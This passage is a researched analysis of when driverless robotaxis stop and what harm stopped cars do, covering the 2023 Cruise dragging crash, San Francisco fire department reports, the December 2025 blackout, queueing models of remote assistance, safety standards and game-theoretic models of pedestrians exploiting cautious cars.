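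Mission Local (2023) published 55 of the fire department's reports, which span just over a year, and says most date from April 2023 onwards. Several support the first premise. On 22 January, a Cruise car kept advancing towards firefighters and their hoses until a firefighter smashed its window. During a windstorm on 21 March, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape, caught fallen overhead wires on their roof equipment, and continued uphill until the tension in the wire stopped them. The firefighter who reported this noted that a live wire would have been much more hazardous.

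These cars would have done less harm if they had stopped sooner, but most of the benefit comes from slowing down. A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so slowing from 40 to 10 km/h removes about 94 per cent of it. The first premise therefore supports driving very slowly almost as well as it supports stopping.

Firefighters sometimes preferred a stationary car. On 28 July, after a Cruise car came dangerously close to their truck, the crew of Station 5 put a cone on its bonnet. Cruise's representative asked them to remove the cone so that the company could move the car remotely, but they left it there until someone from the company arrived. Cruise's request suggests that a coned car did not always need a technician to reset it, though nobody tested this.

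### The harm a stationary car can do

Most robotaxi stops cause only a short delay, so the second premise is usually true. It is false where other people urgently need the road. In June 2023, driverless cars twice blocked Engine 2 in its station within three days, for more than two minutes the first time and more than eight the second. On 14 July, a Cruise car stopped outside a burning apartment building full of residents and blocked both positions from which a truck could raise its ladder. In another report, a Waymo parked between a fire engine and a burning car, and the firefighters had to walk around it with a charged hose.

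Nicholson and colleagues told the commission that a fire can double in size in one minute. If so, a two-minute delay could let it grow fourfold, and the harm rises faster than the delay. The average response time of a company's field staff is therefore a poor guide to the worst cases.

The fire department's most serious accusation is disputed. The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023) described a department report that two stopped Cruise cars had blocked an ambulance on 14 August. The patient later died in hospital. According to the current title of the AI Incident Database's entry on the case, later reports cleared Cruise of fault. The other reports also give only one side's account, but many describe simple facts that a firefighter could hardly get wrong, such as a car standing in front of a station door.

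The problem continued after Cruise. In July 2026, San Francisco's emergency services were still complaining that driverless cars blocked their routes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). A stopped car can also keep its passengers within reach of an attacker, as has happened to riders in San Francisco.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

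A car may cause harm as it manoeuvres to its stopping place, even if it would be harmless once stopped there. In the best-documented example, no one triggered the manoeuvre on purpose.

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco. Moments later, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

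Cruise commissioned an investigation in two parts. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, examined the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the CPUC, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. They allow a reconstruction to within a fraction of a second:

| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
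|---|---|
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the car is about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
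| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between wheel speeds and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The car reached 7.7 miles per hour while dragging her. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

Exponent traced the second movement to a mistake about the direction of the impact. The collision software worked out where an object had hit the car from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidars that supplied this information had a clear view only of the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact, to which it responded by stopping in the outermost lane. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because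 of an error in the car's stored map. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without recognising what they were.

Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman is more critical of the car's behaviour before the impact. It more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone in time. He also notes that braking at the moment she landed in the lane would have avoided the impact. But the car dragged her 20 feet after it had come to a complete stop, and it could have waited there for its remote staff, which would have delayed traffic by a few seconds.

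The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium preferred pulling over to stopping in the path, and Cruise's car had no fault that ruled out pulling over. But the car did not recognize that a person was underneath it. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car not move until its software has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone under the car.

The crash is weaker evidence against stopping itself. Quinn Emanuel found that the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet if it had not stopped early. It stopped because a mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered another, cruder fallback, although the software never recognised why the wheels were slipping. That fallback kept the car's earlier automatic safety response from making her injuries even worse.

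*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that the published version of the investigation gives no reason why Cruise made its cars pull over after some collisions, beyond a wish to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged the choice. No published document confirms this, but complaints about cars blocking lanes do give a developer a reason to move them sooner, whether a fault or a protester stopped them.

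Cruise's handling of the aftermath damaged the company. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Staff played or tried to play the full video, but connection problems disrupted playback in three of the meetings. They did not mention the dragging to the state and federal regulators. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement, and found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead anyone. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) cautions that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not discuss General Motors' internal deliberations.

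In November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. The company said the updated version would have kept the car stationary, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

### Emergency stops as minimal-risk manoeuvres

Some fallbacks are dangerous even if the car stays stopped. "Safety First for Automated Driving", a white paper by about a dozen carmakers and suppliers, lists an emergency stop alongside a "safe stop" in its table of minimal-risk manoeuvres. *Safety and Security in Automated Driving*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calls the inclusion of an emergency stop surprising but accepts that one may reduce risk in some circumstances.

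The objection is reasonable on a fast road, where the vehicle behind may hit a car that brakes hard. The usual defence is that "minimal" means the least risk still available to the damaged car. Cruise's list of degraded states illustrates this. In the two mildest, the car could keep driving, at least to its depot. In the third it pulled over, and in the fourth it slowed gradually and tried to stop clear of places such as junctions. In the fifth, it had completely lost its main driving functions and stopped quickly in its lane because it could no longer reach a better place.

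In the October crash, an emergency stop would have been much safer than pulling over, which complicates the objection. A manoeuvre's risk depends on the situation, so a fixed ranking from gentle to abrupt can't show which is safest.

### Random faults and chosen triggers

Cruise's chief executive called the October crash an "extremely rare event" and kept the fleet running, according to Koopman. Only five of the 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians that NHTSA examined involved a collision. But that rarity is reassuring only if such events happen by chance, rather than being triggered on purpose.

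Safety analysts usually weight each outcome by how often they expect it to occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 per cent of a fleet's stops each cost 1 unit of harm, such as a short traffic delay. The other 1 per cent cost 200 units each because the car blocks an emergency vehicle. The average cost of a stop is:

(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × 200) = 2.99 units

The average harm from a stop is low only if stops happen at random. Someone who can trigger a stop can wait for one of the bad situations, when it does 200 units of harm, about 67 times the average. More reliable parts reduce the number of random stops but don't prevent deliberate ones.

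The difference can also change which design is better. Suppose a new design halves the cost of the worst stops to 100 units but raises the cost of ordinary ones to 2.2. The average becomes:

(0.99 × 2.2) + (0.01 × 100) = 3.178 units

An analyst who considered only random stops would reject this design. Now let q be the share of all stops that an attacker triggers at the worst moment. The two designs cost the same when:

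2.99(1 − q) + 200q = 3.178(1 − q) + 100q

This gives q ≈ 0.0019. If attackers choose more than about one stop in 530, the new design does less harm overall.

For the same reason, Wan and colleagues consider a planning flaw more serious if an attacker can trigger it than if it only causes stops by accident.

The figure of 200 is an upper limit, because many people who stop cars are not trying to cause as much harm as possible. Safe Street Rebel said it avoided bus stops and junctions, and the men who blocked Amina V.'s car wanted her phone number. The frequency of attacks is also hard to estimate, because a popular video can multiply them within days, whereas the failure rate of a brake sensor stays fairly steady from month to month.

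Even without an attacker, the average may be too optimistic if it is based on the assumption that stops and emergencies are unrelated. The San Francisco fire department filed four of its 55 reports on 21 March 2023, more than on any other day, during the windstorm that brought down a record number of trees. The storm disrupted the cars while also keeping fire crews busy. The blackout of December 2025 also stopped robotaxis while the city was dealing with an emergency.

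### How the standards divide the problem

Carmakers divide this work among three standards, according to the cause of the harm.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in the situation where it could happen) and controllability (how easily the people involved could avoid the harm). The three ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are, from level A, the least strict, to level D. An event with the highest severity that almost nobody could control gets level D if the situation is common, but only level A if it is very rare.

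That reduction makes sense for random faults, which are unlikely to coincide with a rare situation, but not for deliberate triggers, because an attacker can wait for the situation to arise. The standard also calls for a "safe state" after a failure. For a driverless car this is usually a stop, so engineers may treat the stop as the remedy and never assess it as a hazard.

ISO 21448 covers harm from "functional insufficiencies", where a function is inadequate for the situation even though nothing has malfunctioned. The Cruise crash fits this category because Exponent identified no hardware or software failure as its source. The oversized safety margins that PlanFuzz found in Apollo and Autoware fit it too. The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of a function. Engineers can therefore use it to study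 how a car responds to a cone on its bonnet, but it has no method for estimating what someone who puts cones there on purpose will do next.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, analysts do assume an adversary. They identify what an attacker could damage, then combine the impact with the feasibility of the attack, which can depend on the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity the attacker needs. This suits deliberate triggers much better than an exposure rating does, and placing a traffic cone would score as extremely feasible. But the standard is about protecting a vehicle's electronics, software and data. It fits laser spoofing, which falsifies sensor data, but not a person standing in the road, because the sensor data is then accurate and the car responds as its designers intended.

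A security team could still include such a case by treating the car's ability to drive as something to protect, since loss of availability is a form of damage under the standard, but nothing clearly requires the team to do so. Under ISO 26262, companies must keep their safety and security teams in contact, but this helps only if one of them recognises a problem. When a protester stops a car with a cone, the safety team may find no malfunction and the security team may find no intrusion.

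The carmakers' white paper was an attempt to join safety and cybersecurity. Shostack + Friends Blog describes it as the security specialists' case for fitting their work into established safety disciplines, which "generally do not consider cybersecurity problems". In 2020, ISO published a version of it as ISO/TR 4804, a technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements.

In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, the US regulator NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters. The agency called the failure to respond properly a "functional insufficiency", the term used in ISO 21448, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The letter does not mention deliberate interference. But a car that can quickly clear the way for a fire engine reduces the harm from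 the worst stops, including those caused on purpose.

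## When many cars stop at once

The harm from a stop also depends on how many other cars have stopped at the same time. Dozens or hundreds of robotaxis stopped at once at least three times between December 2025 and July 2026. Such large clusters would hardly ever occur if stops were independent. For example, if each of 1,000 robotaxis independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stranded at any given moment, one car would be stranded on average, and the chance of finding ten or more stranded at once would be less than one in a million.

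Stops cluster because the cars in a fleet have much in common. They run the same software, so a scene that stops one car is likely to stop the others. They request help from the same remote staff, often over the same phone networks. They also use the same streets, where one stopped robotaxi can trap those behind it.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), PG&E said the main outage began at 1.09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected.

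Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car also waits for remote staff to confirm that it may go.

This arrangement worked for several hours. Waymo wrote three days later, in the blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But Waymo told the state regulator that confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m. and restored most of it the next day.

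It is unclear why the surge came two hours after the outage peaked, and Waymo's filing gives no reason. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars were encountering more dark signals by evening. Nightfall and heavier traffic may also have made junctions harder for the software to interpret.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about 1.9 per car. A summary by the county transport authority, SFCTA (2026), reported these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That can't be right, because Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's statement that the car drove on after more than 96 per cent of the stops.

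Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. Each long stop lasted at least two minutes, so together they add up to at least 53 hours, and probably much more. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

### Delayed ambulances and a jammed hotline

At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

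City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. The city therefore had the most trouble reaching the company when it most needed cars moved. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said crews ended up moving many stalled cars themselves. Waymo knew of two such cases.

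Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that on 9 January a Waymo representative told the regulator that the number of stalled cars was a trade secret. Waymo released the number three weeks later.

At a city hearing on 2 March, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said the company had not suspended service sooner because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips in progress. He called Waymo's delay in establishing communication with the city unacceptable. Waymo's representatives would not say how many cars each remote worker supports or when the company would have more capacity.

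### Why staff answered late

At first, experts suspected the phone network, because the blackout had also knocked out cellular service. The legal scholar Smith considered this and two other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have rejected the remote staff's suggestions, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle.

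Waymo's account suggests overload. The high share of cars that drove on supports this explanation, because a car with no connection could not have received the confirmation it was waiting for. Some cars may still have had a poor connection.

Smith also noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear the third car in a line before the first, which leaves the line blocked. He argues that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

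Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the stoppage an "operational management failure". The cars did behave as designed, but the design included a rule that they wait for confirmation, which Waymo had introduced during its early deployment and had not adapted to a much larger fleet. So the fault was partly in the software's design.

Smith adds that a system is arguably Level 3, not Level 4, if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

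Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that it can respond sooner. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request.

### How a short question can stop hundreds of cars

A simple queue with invented numbers shows how quickly a backlog can immobilise a fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars are out during a blackout. Each drives for 15 minutes on average, then stops and requests confirmation. Twenty staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request.

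One person can answer 120 requests an hour, so 20 people can answer 2,400. If all the cars were moving, they would send 4,000. The backlog grows at first, but a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. Demand therefore falls until it matches what the staff can handle. If m is the number of cars still moving, each sending four requests an hour, this happens when:

4m = 2,400, so m = 600

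The other 400 cars stand still. Staff release 2,400 cars an hour, so each car is stationary for 400 ÷ 2,400 of an hour, or 10 minutes. It waits 9.5 minutes for an answer, which takes 30 seconds. If requests come at random, about 250 cars would be standing after 15 minutes. Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after requests surged, and by that point the number would be about 390.

When staff cannot keep up, the general formula for the time a car spends at each stop is:

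time stopped = (N × s ÷ c) − T

N is the number of cars, s is the time per answer, c is the number of staff, and T is the driving time between requests. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Cars moving | Cars standing still | Wait before staff respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 9.5 minutes |
| 25 staff instead of 20 | 750 | 250 | 4.5 minutes |
| 40 staff instead of 20 | About 970 | About 30 | Almost none |
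| A request after 20 minutes of driving | 800 | 200 | 4.5 minutes |
| A request after 30 minutes of driving | About 980 | About 20 | Almost none |
| 60 seconds per answer | 300 | 700 | 34 minutes |

Up to about 32 staff, each extra person puts 30 more cars back on the road. Beyond that, extra staff make little difference because there is no backlog left. Halving the number of requests works about as well as doubling the staff, so Waymo's software change could help without any hiring. The outcome in the last row is a risk because staff may need longer than usual to judge an unfamiliar scene.

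The model leaves out cars that block one another. If a quarter of staff responses went to cars stuck behind another robotaxi, staff would release only 1,800 cars an hour, and 550 would stand still.

### Why ordinary staffing rules fail

A company that planned for normal days would have far fewer than 20 people on duty. Call centres often use the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability P that a caller has to wait. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote staff:

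P = X ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + X), where X = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

In this formula, N is the number of staff and A is the average number who are busy.

Suppose that on a normal day each of the 1,000 cars needs help once every five hours. That makes 200 requests an hour, so A is 200 ÷ 120, or about 1.7. With six staff, the formula gives less than a 1 per cent chance of a car having to wait. In the blackout, those six people would keep 180 cars moving and leave 820 standing for more than an hour at a time.

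The formula assumes that requests for help arrive independently. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) makes a similar assumption when it calculates how many supervisors a fleet needs. Under that assumption, a large shared team is efficient because some cars need little help while others need more. A blackout removes this advantage because every car needs help at once.

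*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies requests that reach remote workers in large batches. It focuses on a system in which a single car sends workers many possible versions of the next few seconds, but notes that disasters also produce batches. In its model, the number of staff needed grows in proportion to batch size. A company that wanted to be ready for its whole fleet to stop would have to employ many people who usually had nothing to do.

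Goodall estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support every car in the United States if all were automated and each needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. But Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment. If they all needed help at once, the last would wait more than half an hour, even with all 19,072 operators on duty.

### Fireworks, floods and the Wuhan failure

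Waymo's blackout fix addresses dark traffic signals, but other conditions can still affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people crowded into San Francisco's northern waterfront for fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymos became stranded in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reported that more than 30 got stuck in the event's only parking area and blocked it for hours.

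How much of the gridlock the Waymos caused is disputed. The mayor wrote that they had blocked key streets and "ultimately" brought traffic to a standstill. Barmann (2026) reported in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that Uber, which competes with Waymo for riders, also blamed Waymo's cars in a letter to the city. Waymo pointed to unplanned road closures.

The transport campaigner Christopher Kucera criticised Waymo but mainly blamed the lack of public transport near the bridge. *Lack of Good Transit is the Real Culprit* (Kucera, 2026) describes human drivers stuck for hours and shuttle buses that were already full and standing in traffic before the show began. The Waymos probably made an existing jam worse and harder to clear.

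In a crowd like that, cars can block one another even when remote staff have no backlog of requests. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that when the leading car in a queue of robotaxis gets confused, those behind it become "paperweights" and block the road. A long wait can also drain a car's battery, and then remote staff can't get it moving even if they respond promptly. Neither the queue calculation nor Waymo's blackout fix covers these problems.

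Waymo paused its San Francisco service again on 18 November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

The largest known stoppage outside the United States happened in Wuhan, China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than a hundred Apollo Go robotaxis stopped, some on overpasses and elevated roads, according to Gioino (2026). Baidu runs the service and also develops the Apollo software that PlanFuzz tested. Its Wuhan fleet had over 1,000 cars, so roughly a tenth of them may have stopped.

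Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that the failure was thought to have triggered safety stops. If so, the cars were in their safety fallback, not waiting for staff to confirm that the road was clear, as cars in San Francisco had been. More staff would then have done little good.

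Where the cars stopped mattered more to passengers than why. One man spent nearly two hours in a car stopped in the middle of a ring road while trucks sped past on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reported that his calls from the rear-seat screen kept cutting off. Police said the doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into traffic. Videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, though police reported no injuries.

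### Stopping many cars on purpose

Nobody tampered with Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout, but it showed that one condition affecting many streets can stop hundreds of working cars, and that the company may then be unable to get them moving again quickly. It does not show that protesters could do the same. Safe Street Rebel stopped at most about ten cars in a night, one at a time. In the invented example, 20 staff on a normal day could handle another 2,200 requests an hour before falling behind, far more than a few people with cones could cause. Stopping a car during a blackout could still make matters worse, because that car would join an already long queue.

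The closest known case to a deliberate mass stop is a prank from July 2025. Riley Walz, a San Francisco software engineer, said 50 people went to the city's longest dead-end street at dusk and all ordered a Waymo at once. Nobody took the rides, and Waymo charged each person $5, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street In Prankster's DDOS Attack* (2025).

The story comes largely from what Walz posted that October, three months later. His pictures show a line of Waymos, so the gathering very likely took place. But 50 is the number of people he said placed orders, and there appears to be no independent count of the cars that arrived. News outlets also disagreed about the location. SFist guessed it was near the Presidio, while Hoodline (2025) put it near Coit Tower, on the other side of the city's northern waterfront.

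Reports also differ on how far the disruption spread. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026) says Waymo disabled rides until the next morning, which could suggest a citywide shutdown. Bedigan (2025) limits the shutdown to the immediate area, which is more plausible for a jam on one street.

Walz called the prank a "DDOS", a denial-of-service attack launched from many computers at once. The comparison is fair, because ordinary bookings sent the cars to a narrow street with one way out. In the semantic attacks that Wan and colleagues studied, by contrast, the cars would misread the scene.

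The method took about one person per car, so it was no more efficient than putting cones on bonnets. The effect outlasted the gathering because Waymo then switched off service nearby. Futurism's *End of the Road* quotes Walz as saying that the gathering probably wasn't much different from the end of a big concert. The jam on 4 July a year later lends some support to his comparison.

To stop a whole fleet with little effort, someone would need to interfere with something all its cars rely on. Goodall considers how governments might do this in an emergency, for instance by having map providers mark every road in an area as closed. He notes that Waymo and Cruise together accounted for 99 per cent of driverless miles in California, so officials would need help from only a few companies. A stranger in the street would have to break into a company's systems to do the same.

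## What makes people trigger the stop, and what the law does about it

Stopping a whole fleet is difficult, but anyone on the pavement can stop one robotaxi. On one view, a guaranteed stop therefore hands control of the car to strangers. The argument has four premises:

1. The stop is predictable.
2. The trigger is cheap.
3. The car cannot distinguish a staged cause from a real one.
4. The person who stages it risks little.

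All four are close to true for a robotaxi waiting at a traffic light, where Amina V. and Sherman Watson both had trouble, but they are easier to dispute elsewhere.

A driverless car stops predictably only if it has room to brake and its software reacts in time. Cruise's software did not in October 2023. Jumping in front of a moving robotaxi is still dangerous, so the stop is predictable mainly when the car is slow or stationary.

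Stopping a car has always been easy, since a cone or a person in the road will stop an ordinary taxi too. The difference with a robotaxi is that nobody inside will get out to remove the cone or argue with whoever is responsible. Each stop also takes up somebody's time at one particular car, which is why Safe Street Rebel managed only about ten on its best night.

Remote staff can often recognise a staged cause through the car's cameras, and a company can compare recordings over several weeks and notice the same man in them. Such recognition usually comes too late to prevent the stop. The delay may not matter, because a car should not hit a person in the road, even one who is standing there for a bad reason.

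Whether the person risks little depends on the police, the prosecutor and the company that owns the car, and their responses have varied widely.

Even if all four premises hold, "control" is too strong a word, because the stranger can stop the car but cannot choose where it goes. The argument also assumes that strangers have a motive to stop it. Train passengers have long had an emergency handle that works predictably and is easy to pull, and the driver can't tell whether someone pulled it as a prank or because of a heart attack. Railways kept the handle and set a penalty for misuse. But a passenger who pulls it is on board with witnesses, while someone who stops a robotaxi can walk away.

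### Pedestrians and cautious cars as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each wants the other to give way, but a collision is the worst outcome for both. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Adam Millard-Ball (2018) saw the same conflict at pedestrian crossings and used game theory to work out who would give way if the car had no human driver.

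On most streets today, pedestrians yield to cars, even with the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car doesn't get drunk or distracted, and it follows the law. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) argues that pedestrians can therefore cross in front of one with impunity, as long as it has enough distance to brake.

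A simplified version of the pedestrian's choice shows why the outcome reverses. Let W be the cost of waiting, C the cost of a collision and p the chance that the car will not stop. Stepping out is the better choice when:

p × C < W

Suppose waiting takes 10 seconds and being hit is as bad as losing a million seconds. The pedestrian should step out only if the chance of being hit is below 1 in 100,000, and few people could be that sure an unknown driver would stop. If the car always stops, the chance is zero, and stepping out is better than waiting however bad a collision would be.

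Millard-Ball expected this to slow driverless cars so much in dense city centres that people might prefer to walk or cycle. He wrote that a passenger's trip would resemble "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", as quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. Cities could respond by putting fences along pavements and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly, or by redesigning streets for pedestrians. He had not tried stepping in front of a driverless car himself.

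His joke touches on the model's assumption that pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless. The Drive noted that they can't exploit the cars otherwise, and that identifying them would be hard while most traffic still had human drivers. This objection is much weaker now that Waymo's roof sensors make its cars easy to recognise.

A more serious limitation is that Millard-Ball's model describes a pedestrian who wants to cross the street and is out of the way in seconds, whereas the men who blocked Amina V. wanted to keep the car there. The model explains why it is safe to stand in front of a robotaxi, but it cannot predict how many people would want to stop one from leaving.

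Later models added other road users and pedestrians' feelings about crossing. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, asked whether human drivers as well as pedestrians would dominate the road because driverless cars are cautious, and suggested that cities might need new traffic rules. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) examined a game in which the pedestrian feels uneasy about crossing in front of a vehicle. When the unease is slight, in one equilibrium both sides choose at random, so the pedestrian sometimes crosses. When it is strong enough, the only equilibrium is for the pedestrian to wait. Embarrassment or guilt could therefore restrain people even if fear of injury no longer did.

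### Whether people exploit cautious cars

Sequential Chicken, a model from 2018, represents a pedestrian and a vehicle approaching the same point. On each turn, both choose to move either one square (slow) or two (fast). The value of any position depends on the four positions that could follow it, so a computer can solve the game by working backwards from the end. In the solution, both sides become more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. The small remaining chance of a collision gives each side a reason to yield.

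Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the model with a real vehicle for the first time. Twenty-seven people each walked across its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to put a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to match. A person on board held down a handle and could stop the vehicle at once by letting go.

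Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the contests. The experimenter started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushes the result towards an even split, so the figure doesn't measure how often pedestrians would win on a street. The vehicle also did not always yield, unlike the cars in Millard-Ball's model.

The participants' behaviour fitted the model best if they considered entering the collision zone at the same time as the vehicle only as bad as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox had expected a far larger value for a real collision. They suggest several reasons for the low value, including the slow speed, the discomfort of a near miss (which the model grouped with collisions) and trust in the person holding the handle.

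That trust affected some participants. The operator made three emergency stops, and all the people involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without this safety feature. This is the most direct experimental evidence that a guaranteed stop encourages people to cross more aggressively, but it comes from only three of 540 crossings, with a vehicle too slow to do much harm.

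Evidence from real traffic mostly concerns drivers. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), a study of how drivers merge in front of Waymo's cars, reviews earlier findings. In one field experiment, participants accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an automated vehicle, which the experimenters attributed to its defensive driving. Wen and colleagues likewise found in Waymo's data that drivers followed its cars at shorter intervals. Shorter intervals could also mean that drivers find the cars predictable, so they are weaker evidence of exploitation than smaller gaps.

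Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found national differences in how people treat artificial partners, so experience in San Francisco may be a poor guide to behaviour in Tokyo or London.

People seem to take advantage of cautious cars in small ways, such as taking a tighter gap or stepping off the kerb earlier. There is much less evidence that they commonly go on to block the cars. The gridlock Millard-Ball described has not happened, but he was writing about a city in 2050 where most cars drive themselves, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

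### What it costs to block a car

The same reasoning applies to someone whose only aim is to make the car stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking a car is worth 20 to this person. If the car has a human driver, there is a 1 per cent chance of an injury that costs 10,000. Whether the car has a driver or not, there is a 2 per cent chance of a fine of 500.

| | Human driver | Driverless car |
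|---|---|---|
| Value of blocking the car | 20 | 20 |
| Expected cost of injury | 1% × 10,000 = 100 | 0 |
| Expected cost of the fine | 2% × 500 = 10 | 2% × 500 = 10 |
| Total expected cost | 110 | 10 |
| Net result | −90 | +10 |

Only the driverless car is worth blocking. The fine is the same in both columns, but it hardly matters when there is a human driver, because nearly all the deterrence comes from fear of injury. With a driverless car, that fear is gone and only the law is left to deter people. To do so, the fine would have to exceed 1,000 at the same chance of punishment, or the chance would have to exceed 4 per cent with the fine still at 500.

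The comparison depends heavily on the 1 per cent chance of injury. If it were below 0.1 per cent, blocking the human driver would also be worthwhile. The chance could realistically be that low at a red light, where a taxi is already stopped.

### The Denver egg-thrower

Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026, and that autumn a bearded man with a ponytail began stopping his Toyota Corolla in front of its cars, blocking them in with traffic cones and throwing eggs at them. Waymo counted at least 30 such episodes, and a company investigator reported seven of them to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). The police believe one man is responsible for all of them.

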